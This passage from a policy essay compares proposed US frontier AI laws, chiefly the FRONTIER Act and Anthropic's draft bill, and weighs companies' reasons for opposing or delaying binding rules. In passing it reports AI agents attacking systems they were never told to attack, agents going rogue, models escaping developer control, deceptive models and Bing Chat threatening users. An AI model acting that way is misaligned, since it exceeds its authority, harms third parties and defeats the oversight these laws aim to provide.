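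Companies can easily abuse this explanation, because every bill has flaws and a company can always say it wanted a different one. Whether the explanation is good depends on the details of the disputes and on what the company proposes instead.

### Disclosure or approval before release

People who prefer disclosure rules usually doubt that anyone can yet tell a safe model from a dangerous one. They argue that if developers publish their methods for assessing safety, outsiders can compare them, and little is lost if the methods turn out to be wrong. People who prefer approval rules reply that a developer can publish a warning about a model and still release it.

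Whether compulsory testing is worthwhile depends largely on how accurate the tests are. Suppose ten of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, each would cause $100 billion of damage if released, and blocking a safe model costs $2 billion. A test that catches nine of the ten dangerous models and fails a tenth of the safe ones would prevent $900 billion of damage at a cost of $198 billion. Compulsory testing would be well worth it, even though 92% of the models it blocked were safe. A test with the same false alarm rate that caught only one of the ten would prevent $100 billion of damage and still cost $198 billion.

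The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, doubts that good enough tests exist. It criticised a proposed federal framework because experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control, self-improvement or even the ability to help with weapons. The framework left a government centre to develop the methods later with the companies whose systems it would test. The criticism also applies to disclosure rules, since a developer can't reliably report a serious incident until someone defines what counts as one. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

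The FRONTIER Act is meant to get around the missing tests by requiring would-be verifiers to propose their own. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, an applicant for a licence must submit its benchmarks and methods, with a plan for updating them as models change. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security decides whether the plan is adequate. Congress therefore doesn't have to write a test into law, but the Under Secretary still needs some way to recognise a good test.

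### Liability or licensing

Liability appeals to people who think developers know more about their models than officials do. In 2024, Anthropic wanted California to build SB 1047 around liability. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* quoted the company's proposal to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Anthropic argued that catastrophes were still hypothetical and that developers were still working out the best practices.

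Amodei now thinks liability isn't enough by itself and wants regulation too. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes from Amodei's November essay, companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and obeying a safety law shouldn't protect them from lawsuits. Two years earlier, his company had come fairly close to the view that liability was enough, at least for the bill then being debated.

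Licensing can prevent harms that no company could pay for. But it gives regulators a great deal of power over a technology they may not understand, which worries some people who take catastrophic risk seriously.

### Ball's case against a central regulator

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball accepts much of what the AI companies say about risk. He expects AI to match or exceed people soon at a wide range of mental work, and malicious actors to become more capable as a result. He also thinks researchers don't fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. But he argues against making a single government regulator responsible for managing these risks.

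Ball would rather regulate the company than the model, and his main practical reason is how quickly AI changes. He estimates that algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year while computing also gets cheaper, so a capability that is expensive today will cost about a tenth as much in roughly twelve months. A rule aimed at today's frontier will therefore soon cover much smaller companies, and it may also miss new frontier models. Lawmakers set thresholds before developers began using large amounts of reinforcement learning to teach finished models to reason, and Ball says many of those thresholds would have missed the resulting models, which were plainly at the frontier.

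He also thinks nobody knows yet which kind of oversight works best, so he wants several kinds to compete. His scheme has these steps:

1. The government authorises and oversees private bodies, as many as it sees fit.
2. A developer chooses one of them, or chooses to stay out.
3. The private body checks that the developer meets a heightened standard of care.
4. A developer that passes gets protection from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over its customers' misuse of its models.

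Suppose certification costs a developer $50 million a year. A developer that expects to pay $200 million a year in claims over misuse will join, but one that expects to pay $20 million will stay out. The scheme therefore works only if developers take the threat of lawsuits seriously. A careless developer that wrongly thinks its models are harmless would see little to gain from joining, which is a serious weakness when one careless company could cause the catastrophe.

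Developers may also choose the most lenient of the competing private bodies. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they depend on the government noticing which bodies are too lenient, which requires some of the expertise he doubts a regulator would have.

Ball's argument is much stronger against a regulator that writes detailed technical rules than against compulsory oversight in general. The FRONTIER Act keeps something like the private bodies he proposes, but it requires the largest developers to use them and gives those developers no protection from lawsuits in return. A company that agrees with Ball that regulators are slow could still support the Act.

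### The FRONTIER Act and the Anthropic draft bill

Anthropic's draft bill, which its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, later defended in public, also relies on private evaluators. A company spokesperson called the contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The most detailed criticism of the text came from Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, written for the AI newsletter Transformer, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, summarised its main provisions. They differ from those of the FRONTIER Act as follows:

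| Provision | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Causes that count | Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without human oversight; escape from control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control |
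| Who may stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce, by order | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| Rulemaking | An Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and for verifiers | The Commerce Department can't set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe |
| How evaluators qualify | The government licenses them | They register and certify themselves |
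| Who pays evaluators | The developer hires its verifier, under government rules on funding and conflicts of interest | The developer may pay, if the payment doesn't depend on the result |
| State laws that it overrides | New duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits, verification and incident reports | Much the same duties, and state action to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

The harm thresholds are nearly identical, and Anthropic took its figures from California law. Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. The proposals differ more in which causes of harm they cover. A model that helped somebody build a nerve agent could justify an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, but chemical weapons aren't on the draft's list. Automated AI research is also missing from the draft's grounds for blocking a model, although Amodei had asked in June for tests on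 it too. Hashim says the draft handles the risks of such research elsewhere, and he prefers its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment to those in the FRONTIER Act.

The rulemaking difference probably matters most in the long run. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and would require a review of them every year. Under the Anthropic draft, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim calls this indefensible, because Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as next year. The criticism is hard to dispute, since a company that expects the technology to change completely within a year or two shouldn't want a law that officials can't update.

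The FRONTIER Act has a smaller flaw of the same kind. The Under Secretary may raise, but not lower, the size thresholds that decide which developers the Act covers. If efficient training let a smaller company build something dangerous, the Under Secretary could not extend the rules to that company.

The two texts differ less on evaluators than critics sometimes suggest, since the developer chooses and pays the evaluator under both. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Hashim quotes, predicts that evaluators under the draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Banning payment that depends on the result doesn't prevent this, because a developer that dislikes one evaluator's findings can hire another next time.

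A verifier under the FRONTIER Act faces the same temptation but has more to lose. The Under Secretary must revoke its licence if the models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives the verifier a strong reason to report faults. However, the Act also makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless somebody proves wilful misconduct, so a verifier that was merely careless would not have to compensate the victims.

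### State or federal law

Both texts override state law in the areas they regulate and leave child safety laws alone. One argument for this is that one set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty. Cimino also pointed out that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass a law that limits neither state nor federal regulation, so a bill without preemption might be harder to pass.

He said that Anthropic has held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the draft did not set such a standard. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, told Transformer that a law that overrides many state laws should at least create a federal system that can evolve. By that measure, the FRONTIER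 Act offers the states a fair exchange, unlike the Anthropic draft.

Anthropic has accepted part of the criticism. Cimino said the company would revise the preemption language. He said it wants states to keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut down a model. He also said the draft leaves state common law on liability in place.

### Whether the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop

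The fiercest dispute is about emergencies. The FRONTIER Act normally requires the Secretary of Commerce to give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before suspending its model. If the danger is too close for that, the Secretary can suspend the model first and defend the decision afterwards. Breaking an order could cost the developer up to $10 million a day, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

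Under the Anthropic draft, an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to prepare its own detailed case and take it to a federal court. Hashim reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

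Hashim argues that the draft law could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Nathan Calvin of Encode gave him two reasons. The first is that the draft doesn't instruct the judge to consider the harm of not acting against the model. This is probably the weaker reason, because the department would already have had to show a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. The second is that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, which they can at least try to do today. If the draft did this and the federal process proved slow, the public would have less protection in an emergency than with no new law.

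Mowshowitz objects that the government has to take a dangerous model down before arguing about it, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He adds that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company, which would make it harder for the department to build its own case.

Cimino compared the court process to existing law on urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He said the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". The comparison is reasonable in part, because under US workplace safety law the government also has to ask a court to stop an imminent danger. But, as Mowshowitz notes, the court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. Whether Anthropic's approach is defensible depends largely on whether a judge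 could halt a model that quickly.

Bullock criticizes the draft's evaluator rules but has partly defended its limits on emergency powers, arguing that narrow powers make sense if the executive might abuse them. The text of the FRONTIER Act gives his argument some support. The Secretary, a political appointee, must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can issue an order without the Under Secretary's agreement. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the Secretary has already published methods for one. Otherwise, the Secretary could suspend a model based on a written explanation.

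Anthropic also has reason to worry about government power. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the company was in court with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it as a supply chain risk. Another dispute began when a Trump administration export control directive led Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline for everyone. Cimino said the draft wouldn't replace export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, the draft would limit a new power but leave the government free to use the export controls that had already hurt the company.

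How much abuse of a power to suspend AI models is tolerable depends on how bad the catastrophe might be. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and suspending any model costs $5 billion in lost use. Suspending this one prevents $10 billion of expected damage, for a net benefit of $5 billion. A single politically motivated suspension of a harmless model would cancel that out. If the possible damage is $10 trillion, the net benefit is $995 billion, and it would take 199 such suspensions to cancel it.

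A company that believes its own warnings should accept a substantial risk that the government will abuse its power. The best reply is that abuse can do more damage than lost sales. A president who could shut off a company's only product could threaten to do so unless it removed safeguards he disliked, which might make a catastrophe more likely. That danger is a good reason for the expiry dates, quick hearings and reports to Congress in the FRONTIER Act, but a much weaker reason to require the government to win in court before it can act.

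### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after the draft leaked, Amodei published his outline for legislation in the essay of November 30. Stanton lists the five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks every time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, must test frontier models, and the government must be able to block training and internal use as well as release.
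3. Every frontier developer must give embedded evaluators roughly the access that an employee has.
4. A speed limit, such as a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to improve later ones, must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
5. The law must moderate how quickly AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The second principle differs most clearly from the draft. Amodei now wants licensed testers, whereas the draft lets evaluators certify themselves. He would let the government block a model that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public", a much broader test than the draft's imminent risk of 50 casualties from one of three causes. He also wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary decisions. That sounds more like the FRONTIER Act's orders and hearings than the draft's petition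 to a court, though the phrase could cover several designs.

The third, fourth and fifth principles build on Amodei's September essay. Cimino had said in October that some of its ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language. That is a fair explanation for leaving out a speed limit, but not for the self-certified evaluators, because Amodei had been comparing AI testing to aircraft certification since June, and aircraft makers can't appoint just anyone to certify a new plane.

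The essay's position on state law is also a clear move away from the draft that Anthropic had been circulating, which would have set a ceiling on state rules in the areas that matter most for catastrophic risk. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". Those qualifiers leave Anthropic some room to support preemption later.

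### Naming a rule and working for it

A company that keeps rejecting bills as the wrong approach should be able to name a binding rule it would accept, and should work to pass it. The rule has to be specific enough that outsiders can tell whether a bill contains it. It should also require something the company doesn't already do, because supporting a rule it already follows would demand very little of it.

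Asking a company to name a rule that would reduce the danger, and seeing whether it works for that rule, tests its excuse for opposing other rules but not its belief about the risk. Someone might honestly think that no available rule would help, and so have none to name, but he should say so openly instead of telling Congress that he favours sensible regulation. A company could also pass the test for selfish reasons, by working for a rule that burdens its rivals.

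Anthropic passed an easy test of its support for strong rules when it endorsed SB 53, a specific law with financial penalties. Anthropic itself said that the law's requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Its draft bill was a harder test. The company deserves more credit than its critics give it for writing legislative text and taking it to Congress. But the FRONTIER Act had been before Congress since July, and *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) names three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Anthropic's draft was weaker than that bill, which makes offering it to lawmakers an odd way to work for strong rules.

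The November essay proposes stronger rules but in a more tentative form, which Amodei calls "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". He is more specific about China, and Mowshowitz lists three bills on chips and related controls that Amodei wants passed.

OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed licensing in 2023, but the company then opposed a California bill that was much milder than licensing. Its November proposal for limits on superintelligence is still too vague for anyone to check whether a bill includes those limits.

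The FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January. The bill includes licensed verifiers, a power to block internal use and an administrative process for challenging an order, which together cover most of Amodei's second principle. Anthropic could endorse those parts at once, propose its own provisions on security and automated research as amendments, and ask for a narrower preemption clause.

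## The argument that binding rules should wait for dangerous capabilities

A company may agree that governments should one day be able to block dangerous AI models and still oppose a bill granting that power now, because nobody has yet seen the danger clearly enough to write a good law. Anthropic gives roughly this reason for having supported only disclosure laws from 2023 to 2025. In terms of the support condition, a law should reduce the probability of catastrophe more if legislators write it after they have seen the danger. Outsiders can check a prediction that follows from this argument: companies that were waiting for evidence should ask for stricter rules once models show dangerous capabilities, as they did in 2026.

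### The case for waiting

The argument has three premises:

1. Rules written before a danger appears will often aim at the wrong risks.
2. Bad rules are hard to repeal, and they make people less willing to accept better ones later.
3. Disclosure duties cost little in the meantime and gather the evidence for better rules.

The first premise is half of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma alone doesn't favour waiting, because waiting replaces the first problem with the second.

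The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise. Suppose dangerous models would cause expected damage of $50 billion a year from the day they appear. A law written beforehand would prevent 40% of the damage, because it would partly target the wrong risks. A law written after they appear would prevent 80%, but would take two years to pass and enforce. The early law would save $20 billion a year from the first day, and the late law would save $40 billion a year from the start of the third year. Each would have saved $80 billion after four years, so waiting is the better choice over any longer period.

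But if legislators can replace the early law with the better one during those two years, acting early is better by $40 billion, minus what companies spend to comply with the early law. New York amended its RAISE Act the year after passing it, so legislators can correct early laws, though a divided Congress might find it harder. The example also treats all damage as recoverable. If a catastrophe in the first two years could do permanent damage, having a law in place during those years matters far more.

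### If-then commitments

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Holden Karnofsky proposed a way to prepare for a danger without acting too soon. A developer or regulator names a "tripwire" capability in advance, along with the safeguards that must be in place before any model has it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer stops until they are.

In his main example, the tripwire is a model whose coaching would give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of building a chemical or biological weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer of such a model could offer it only in ways that reliably kept this help from a determined user, and would have to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it.

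People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can accept the same commitment to add safeguards once a model has a dangerous capability. Someone who expects that capability next year expects safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects the developer to pay for little more than tests. Testing is the hard part because nobody can ethically let a model try to cause real harm. Developers instead give models easier tasks and try to act while a model is still some way below the danger threshold.

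In 2024, Karnofsky thought it was probably too early for the law to prescribe particular commitments. He sketched a path in which companies would experiment for a year or two, formal standards and outside audits would follow, and regulation might be practical after about two years, around autumn 2026. He didn't expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large profits. He also suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause that applied if another developer ignored them and was close to building a more capable model, so even a trigger stated in advance might not bind a company.

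Legislators can also write a trigger into a statute, so that the costly duties begin only when a model crosses a threshold. In November 2024 Transformer pointed out that a group of researchers calling for "evidence-based" AI policy had asked for something similar, a blueprint matching possible conditions to responses in advance. The case for waiting therefore supports delaying the costly duties, but it is a poor reason to put off deciding what would trigger them.

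### Amodei's essay of June 2026

Amodei made the fullest case for Anthropic's earlier position in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay in which he abandoned it. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already believed AI might one day help make biological weapons that threatened millions, or misbehave in ways that threatened humanity. But it didn't know what form the risks would take or how to test for them. It chose transparency so that evidence from disclosures could later support laws aimed precisely at the worst risks.

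His best support for the first premise comes from Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. He says that when the company gave itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, the likely result was that unimportant ones took up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. He says this happened several times but gives no examples, and the 95% seems to be an illustration rather than a measurement. Still, Anthropic wrote the list itself and wanted it to work, so a legislature might well do worse.

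Amodei also says that disclosure laws "felt like all that was possible" because most policymakers saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology. This second reason doesn't explain Anthropic's hesitation over SB 1047, which California's legislature passed. He says he had mixed feelings about that bill for his first reason, the danger of writing the wrong requirements.

He says the situation changed because of evidence from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how far frontier AI could threaten banks, critical infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. He writes that "now the risks are clearly here," so he proposes compulsory tests and a government power to block or reverse releases.

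Mythos demonstrated only the cyber risk, one of the four for which he wants compulsory tests. He writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may come soon after. So he is now asking for binding rules on dangers that haven't fully appeared, which he thought unwise in 2024. He could reply that the cyber evidence makes his other forecasts more credible and that testing has improved. Both replies are reasonable, but by making them he would accept that a good forecast can justify a law.

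Waiting for clear evidence works best where the first incidents are small, so the case for waiting looks weakest in biology. Amodei says in a footnote that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be far larger.

He applies the same argument for waiting to more aggressive rules. He says these may be needed if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, but "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". He doesn't say what would show that such rules were needed. Three months later Amodei asked for slower progress across the industry, citing AI's faster improvement and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack.

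### Objections to waiting

Legislatures move more slowly than AI progress, as Amodei himself complains. He says AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act, and in June he worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act's sponsors proposed it on July 23, and it had not become law as the year's session neared its end. If a law takes two years to pass and disaster comes one year after the warning, a law started only after the warning will be too late.

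A catastrophe may come without warning. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. That record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. The researchers fear that a narrow focus on observed harm could similarly lead to a "Chernobyl moment" for AI.

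Hassabis called today's AI-driven cyber risks "warning shots" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), and the attack by OpenAI's agents hurt nobody. Those who wanted binding rules to wait can fairly say that the evidence has so far come before any catastrophe. But they didn't know in 2024 that it would, and Hassabis expects more serious biological and nuclear threats to be possible within 18 months.

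AI companies also control much of the evidence that governments are waiting for. Casper and colleagues note that when Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. They add that companies have a legal reason not to write dangers down, since an engineer's email about a fault can help the other side in a lawsuit. Unless the law requires companies to keep records of risk, the evidence may never exist. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations also complained that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models (ARI, 2026).

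The disclosure laws of 2025 were supposed to fill this gap, but OpenAI's experience suggests that they only partly did. In August 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the state to add to its safety law. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), later described the proposed duty in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. If a developer's model breaks into another organisation's systems during development or testing, and obtains or damages protected information, the developer should have to tell the victim promptly in writing. Such incidents are some of the most useful evidence there is, and learning about them should not depend on the developer's goodwill.

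Casper and colleagues accept part of the case for waiting. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They think a lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to pass process rules at once, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

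They list 15 rules and institutions that would do so, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, and the United States only one, a government AI institute. Their list goes well beyond publishing a safety plan. The independent audits that legislators removed from SB 53 in 2025 would have belonged on the list, so a company sincerely waiting for evidence had good reason to push for them.

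The researchers probably underestimate the burden of process rules. They call the danger of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", but a long list of such rules could waste effort in the way Amodei describes. They also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the delaying tactics of tobacco and oil companies. The comparison shows that an industry can abuse such calls, not that everyone who makes one is doing so. One way to detect abuse is to ask what evidence would be enough, because a company that never specifies this can always ask for more.

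*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to get round this by imagining triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears to deceive its developers. It argues that models have since met or nearly met all of them, so companies should now pause. This argument is weaker than holding a company to a real promise, since the post's author chose the triggers with hindsight and some might have been bad ones. Deceptive behaviour in a weak model, for instance, is useful to study and not very dangerous. But the exercise shows how easily models can pass a threshold without anyone acting when nobody has committed to it.

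### Which companies named a trigger

Before 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a framework for their own conduct that tied stronger safeguards, or a pause, to dangerous capabilities. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, though, Google DeepMind's first version left the choice of safeguards to be made case by case. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which presented that version, described risks that might "eventually" go beyond those of present-day models. The companies could therefore describe dangerous capabilities quite precisely when they wanted to. By December 2024, Karnofsky (2024) had also published a sketch of possible tripwires that anyone could have used in a bill.

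Triggers for legislation were much vaguer. Anthropic's was that risks should become "more definite". Altman came closest to a specific trigger with the two capabilities he improvised for the Senate in May 2023, but by November he had set a much higher threshold. *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit* (Mollman, 2023) reports him saying that current models didn't need heavy regulation, and that the world might want collective supervision once a model could match the output of a whole company, then a country, then the world. *Microsoft Economist Warns Bad Actors Will Use AI to Cause Damage* (Bloomberg Law, 2023) reports that Microsoft's chief economist, Michael Schwarz, wanted lawmakers to wait until AI caused "real harm". That is the worst of the three triggers for a catastrophic risk, because it can't be met until somebody has been hurt.

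### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's record best fits the argument for waiting. The company asked for disclosure when there was little evidence of dangerous capabilities, and for compulsory testing once its own model provided more. The fit would be closer if its October draft bill had been as strong as the June essay.

Google's position also became stricter. Its 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan put investment first. In June 2026, its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* cited recent advances in cybersecurity and biology, and proposed an industry-funded regulator under federal oversight. Auditors would at first check only whether a developer followed its own safety framework. Tests of the models themselves might become compulsory in the "longer term", once good standards existed. The audit reports would go confidentially to the regulator, so the public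 would learn little from them.

A month later, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a similar body with a faster timetable. Developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough. Passing the tests would become compulsory once they had proved "effective and robust". The proposal does name a trigger for binding rules, but that trigger depends on the quality of the tests rather than how dangerous the models are. If models became dangerous before the tests had proved reliable, passing them would still be voluntary.

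OpenAI fits the argument less well, because it asked for stricter rules when its models were weaker. Altman proposed licensing in 2023. In June 2026, after Mythos, he went to Washington to argue against requiring government approval for new models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). OpenAI's own blueprint that month called for compulsory evaluation by a Commerce Department testing centre. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the centre couldn't block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. In the same blueprint, OpenAI said it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement in today's systems", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

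OpenAI changed its position only after its own agents misbehaved. By July 29 Altman supported legislation to slow AI development, and Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) linked the change to two agents that had gone rogue. In September OpenAI endorsed the outside safety reviews in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Lehane also announced support for four California bills and said OpenAI had reconsidered some of them because of the "recent jump in capabilities". He wrote that the greater risk now was waiting too long.

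OpenAI does seem to be genuinely responding to evidence, though more to its own embarrassing incident than to a rival's dangerous model. Lehane is less convincing about the company's past positions. He lists SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported", but in August 2025 the company sent Newsom a letter arguing against new state requirements.

Microsoft's support for binding rules also grew and then weakened. Three weeks after Schwarz advised waiting, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a new agency to regulate advanced models, according to Kahn's *Microsoft* (2023). That September, in Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), he endorsed many of the principles in a framework by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley and asked for mandatory "safety brakes" on highly capable AI in critical infrastructure. By May 2025, he was among the witnesses covered in Axios'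 *AI leaders make their hands-off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025), and The Guardian cited reports that Microsoft was lobbying with Google, Meta and Amazon for a ban on state AI regulation. Models became more capable throughout those two years, so a lack of evidence can't explain the retreat.

In July 2026 Smith said in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) that frontier models need assessment before release, but he warned the government not to be "heavy-handed". He also wanted a law because "without rules, businesses can't plan". Export controls had taken Anthropic's strongest models offline in June, and officials had then pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. They had published no criteria for either decision. Hassabis told Axios that the crackdown on Anthropic was "a bit of a wake-up call".

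The companies may therefore have changed position partly because the lack of a law had begun to hurt them more, or because elections were approaching. Any clear set of rules should satisfy a company that mainly wants predictability, but a company that now thinks the danger is greater should also want the government to be able to stop a model. Amodei called for the government to have that power in June, while OpenAI left it out of its blueprint. OpenAI later supported the FRONTIER Act's outside reviews, which would be stronger evidence that it had changed its mind if it also endorsed the Act's power to suspend a model.

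## Investors, capital needs and losses the company would not bear

AI companies need more money than their customers provide, so they raise the rest from investors, who may refuse to buy more shares if a law threatens the company's growth. An executive who fears catastrophe might still oppose the law to keep the company funded. Shareholder ownership can also distort a company's position when money is plentiful, because shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, however much damage a catastrophe does. An executive who acts only for them will therefore ignore most of the harm.

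### Why frontier developers depend on investors

Anthropic's accounts show how much money a frontier developer needs. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an operating loss, largely because it rented $5 billion of computing at short notice. It has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. Spread evenly over two decades, these would cost about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. A company with these commitments needs its sales to keep growing, and a rule that held back its products could leave it short of cash.

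Investors would pay less for a company facing a delay even if it never ran short of money. A share's price reflects expected profits, and investors value a profit less the later it arrives. If they discount future profits by 10% a year, a six-month delay to all of them lowers the company's value by about 4.7%. A company worth $1.4 trillion would lose about $65 billion, and more if customers left for a rival in the meantime. Investors also pay less for a company that might face large lawsuits.

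The need for capital does not seem to be the main reason AI companies opposed safety rules, because in 2024 the companies that depended most on investors were not consistently the strongest opponents. OpenAI needed investors' money and opposed SB 1047. Google and Meta also objected to the bill, even though they could pay for their AI work out of advertising revenue, while Anthropic depended on investors and gave the amended bill lukewarm support. A fear of running out of money can't explain Google and Meta's opposition, but concern for the share price could, since their shareholders would dislike lower profits.

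Anthropic also had more financial freedom by October 2026 than its spending commitments suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. That was only about 15% of what it had promised to spend, but the company could have survived a period of unhappy investors if it had been willing to scale back its plans.

### A company can lose only what it has

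The support condition shows how much difference it makes whose losses an executive counts. Take a company worth $1.4 trillion and a rule that would cost it $14 billion, or 1% of its value. The rule is worth having if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least this much:

| Whose loss counts | Size of the loss | Smallest worthwhile fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| The company's shareholders | $1.4 trillion | 1 percentage point |
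| The public, in a $10 trillion catastrophe | $10 trillion | 0.14 percentage points |
| The public, in human extinction | $80,000 trillion | About one chance in six million |

Once a catastrophe is large enough to destroy the company, its size makes no difference to the shareholders. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, they wouldn't give up more than 10% of the company's value, or $140 billion, for a rule that removed the danger. The public should be willing to pay up to $1 trillion to avoid a 10% chance of losing $10 trillion.

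This mismatch is an ordinary case of an external cost, which a business imposes on people who have no say in its decisions. A factory that pollutes a river also imposes one, but its owners can usually survive the damage and pay for it.

Anthropic has come close to acknowledging that other people would bear some of the losses from an AI catastrophe. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If neither the insurers nor the company could pay, the victims would bear the rest of the loss. The law requires a prospectus to describe the risks to people buying the shares, so Anthropic's was never likely to contain much about the risks to everyone else. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*,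 complained that it contains little about them, and he thinks AI needs a second kind of prospectus to cover them.

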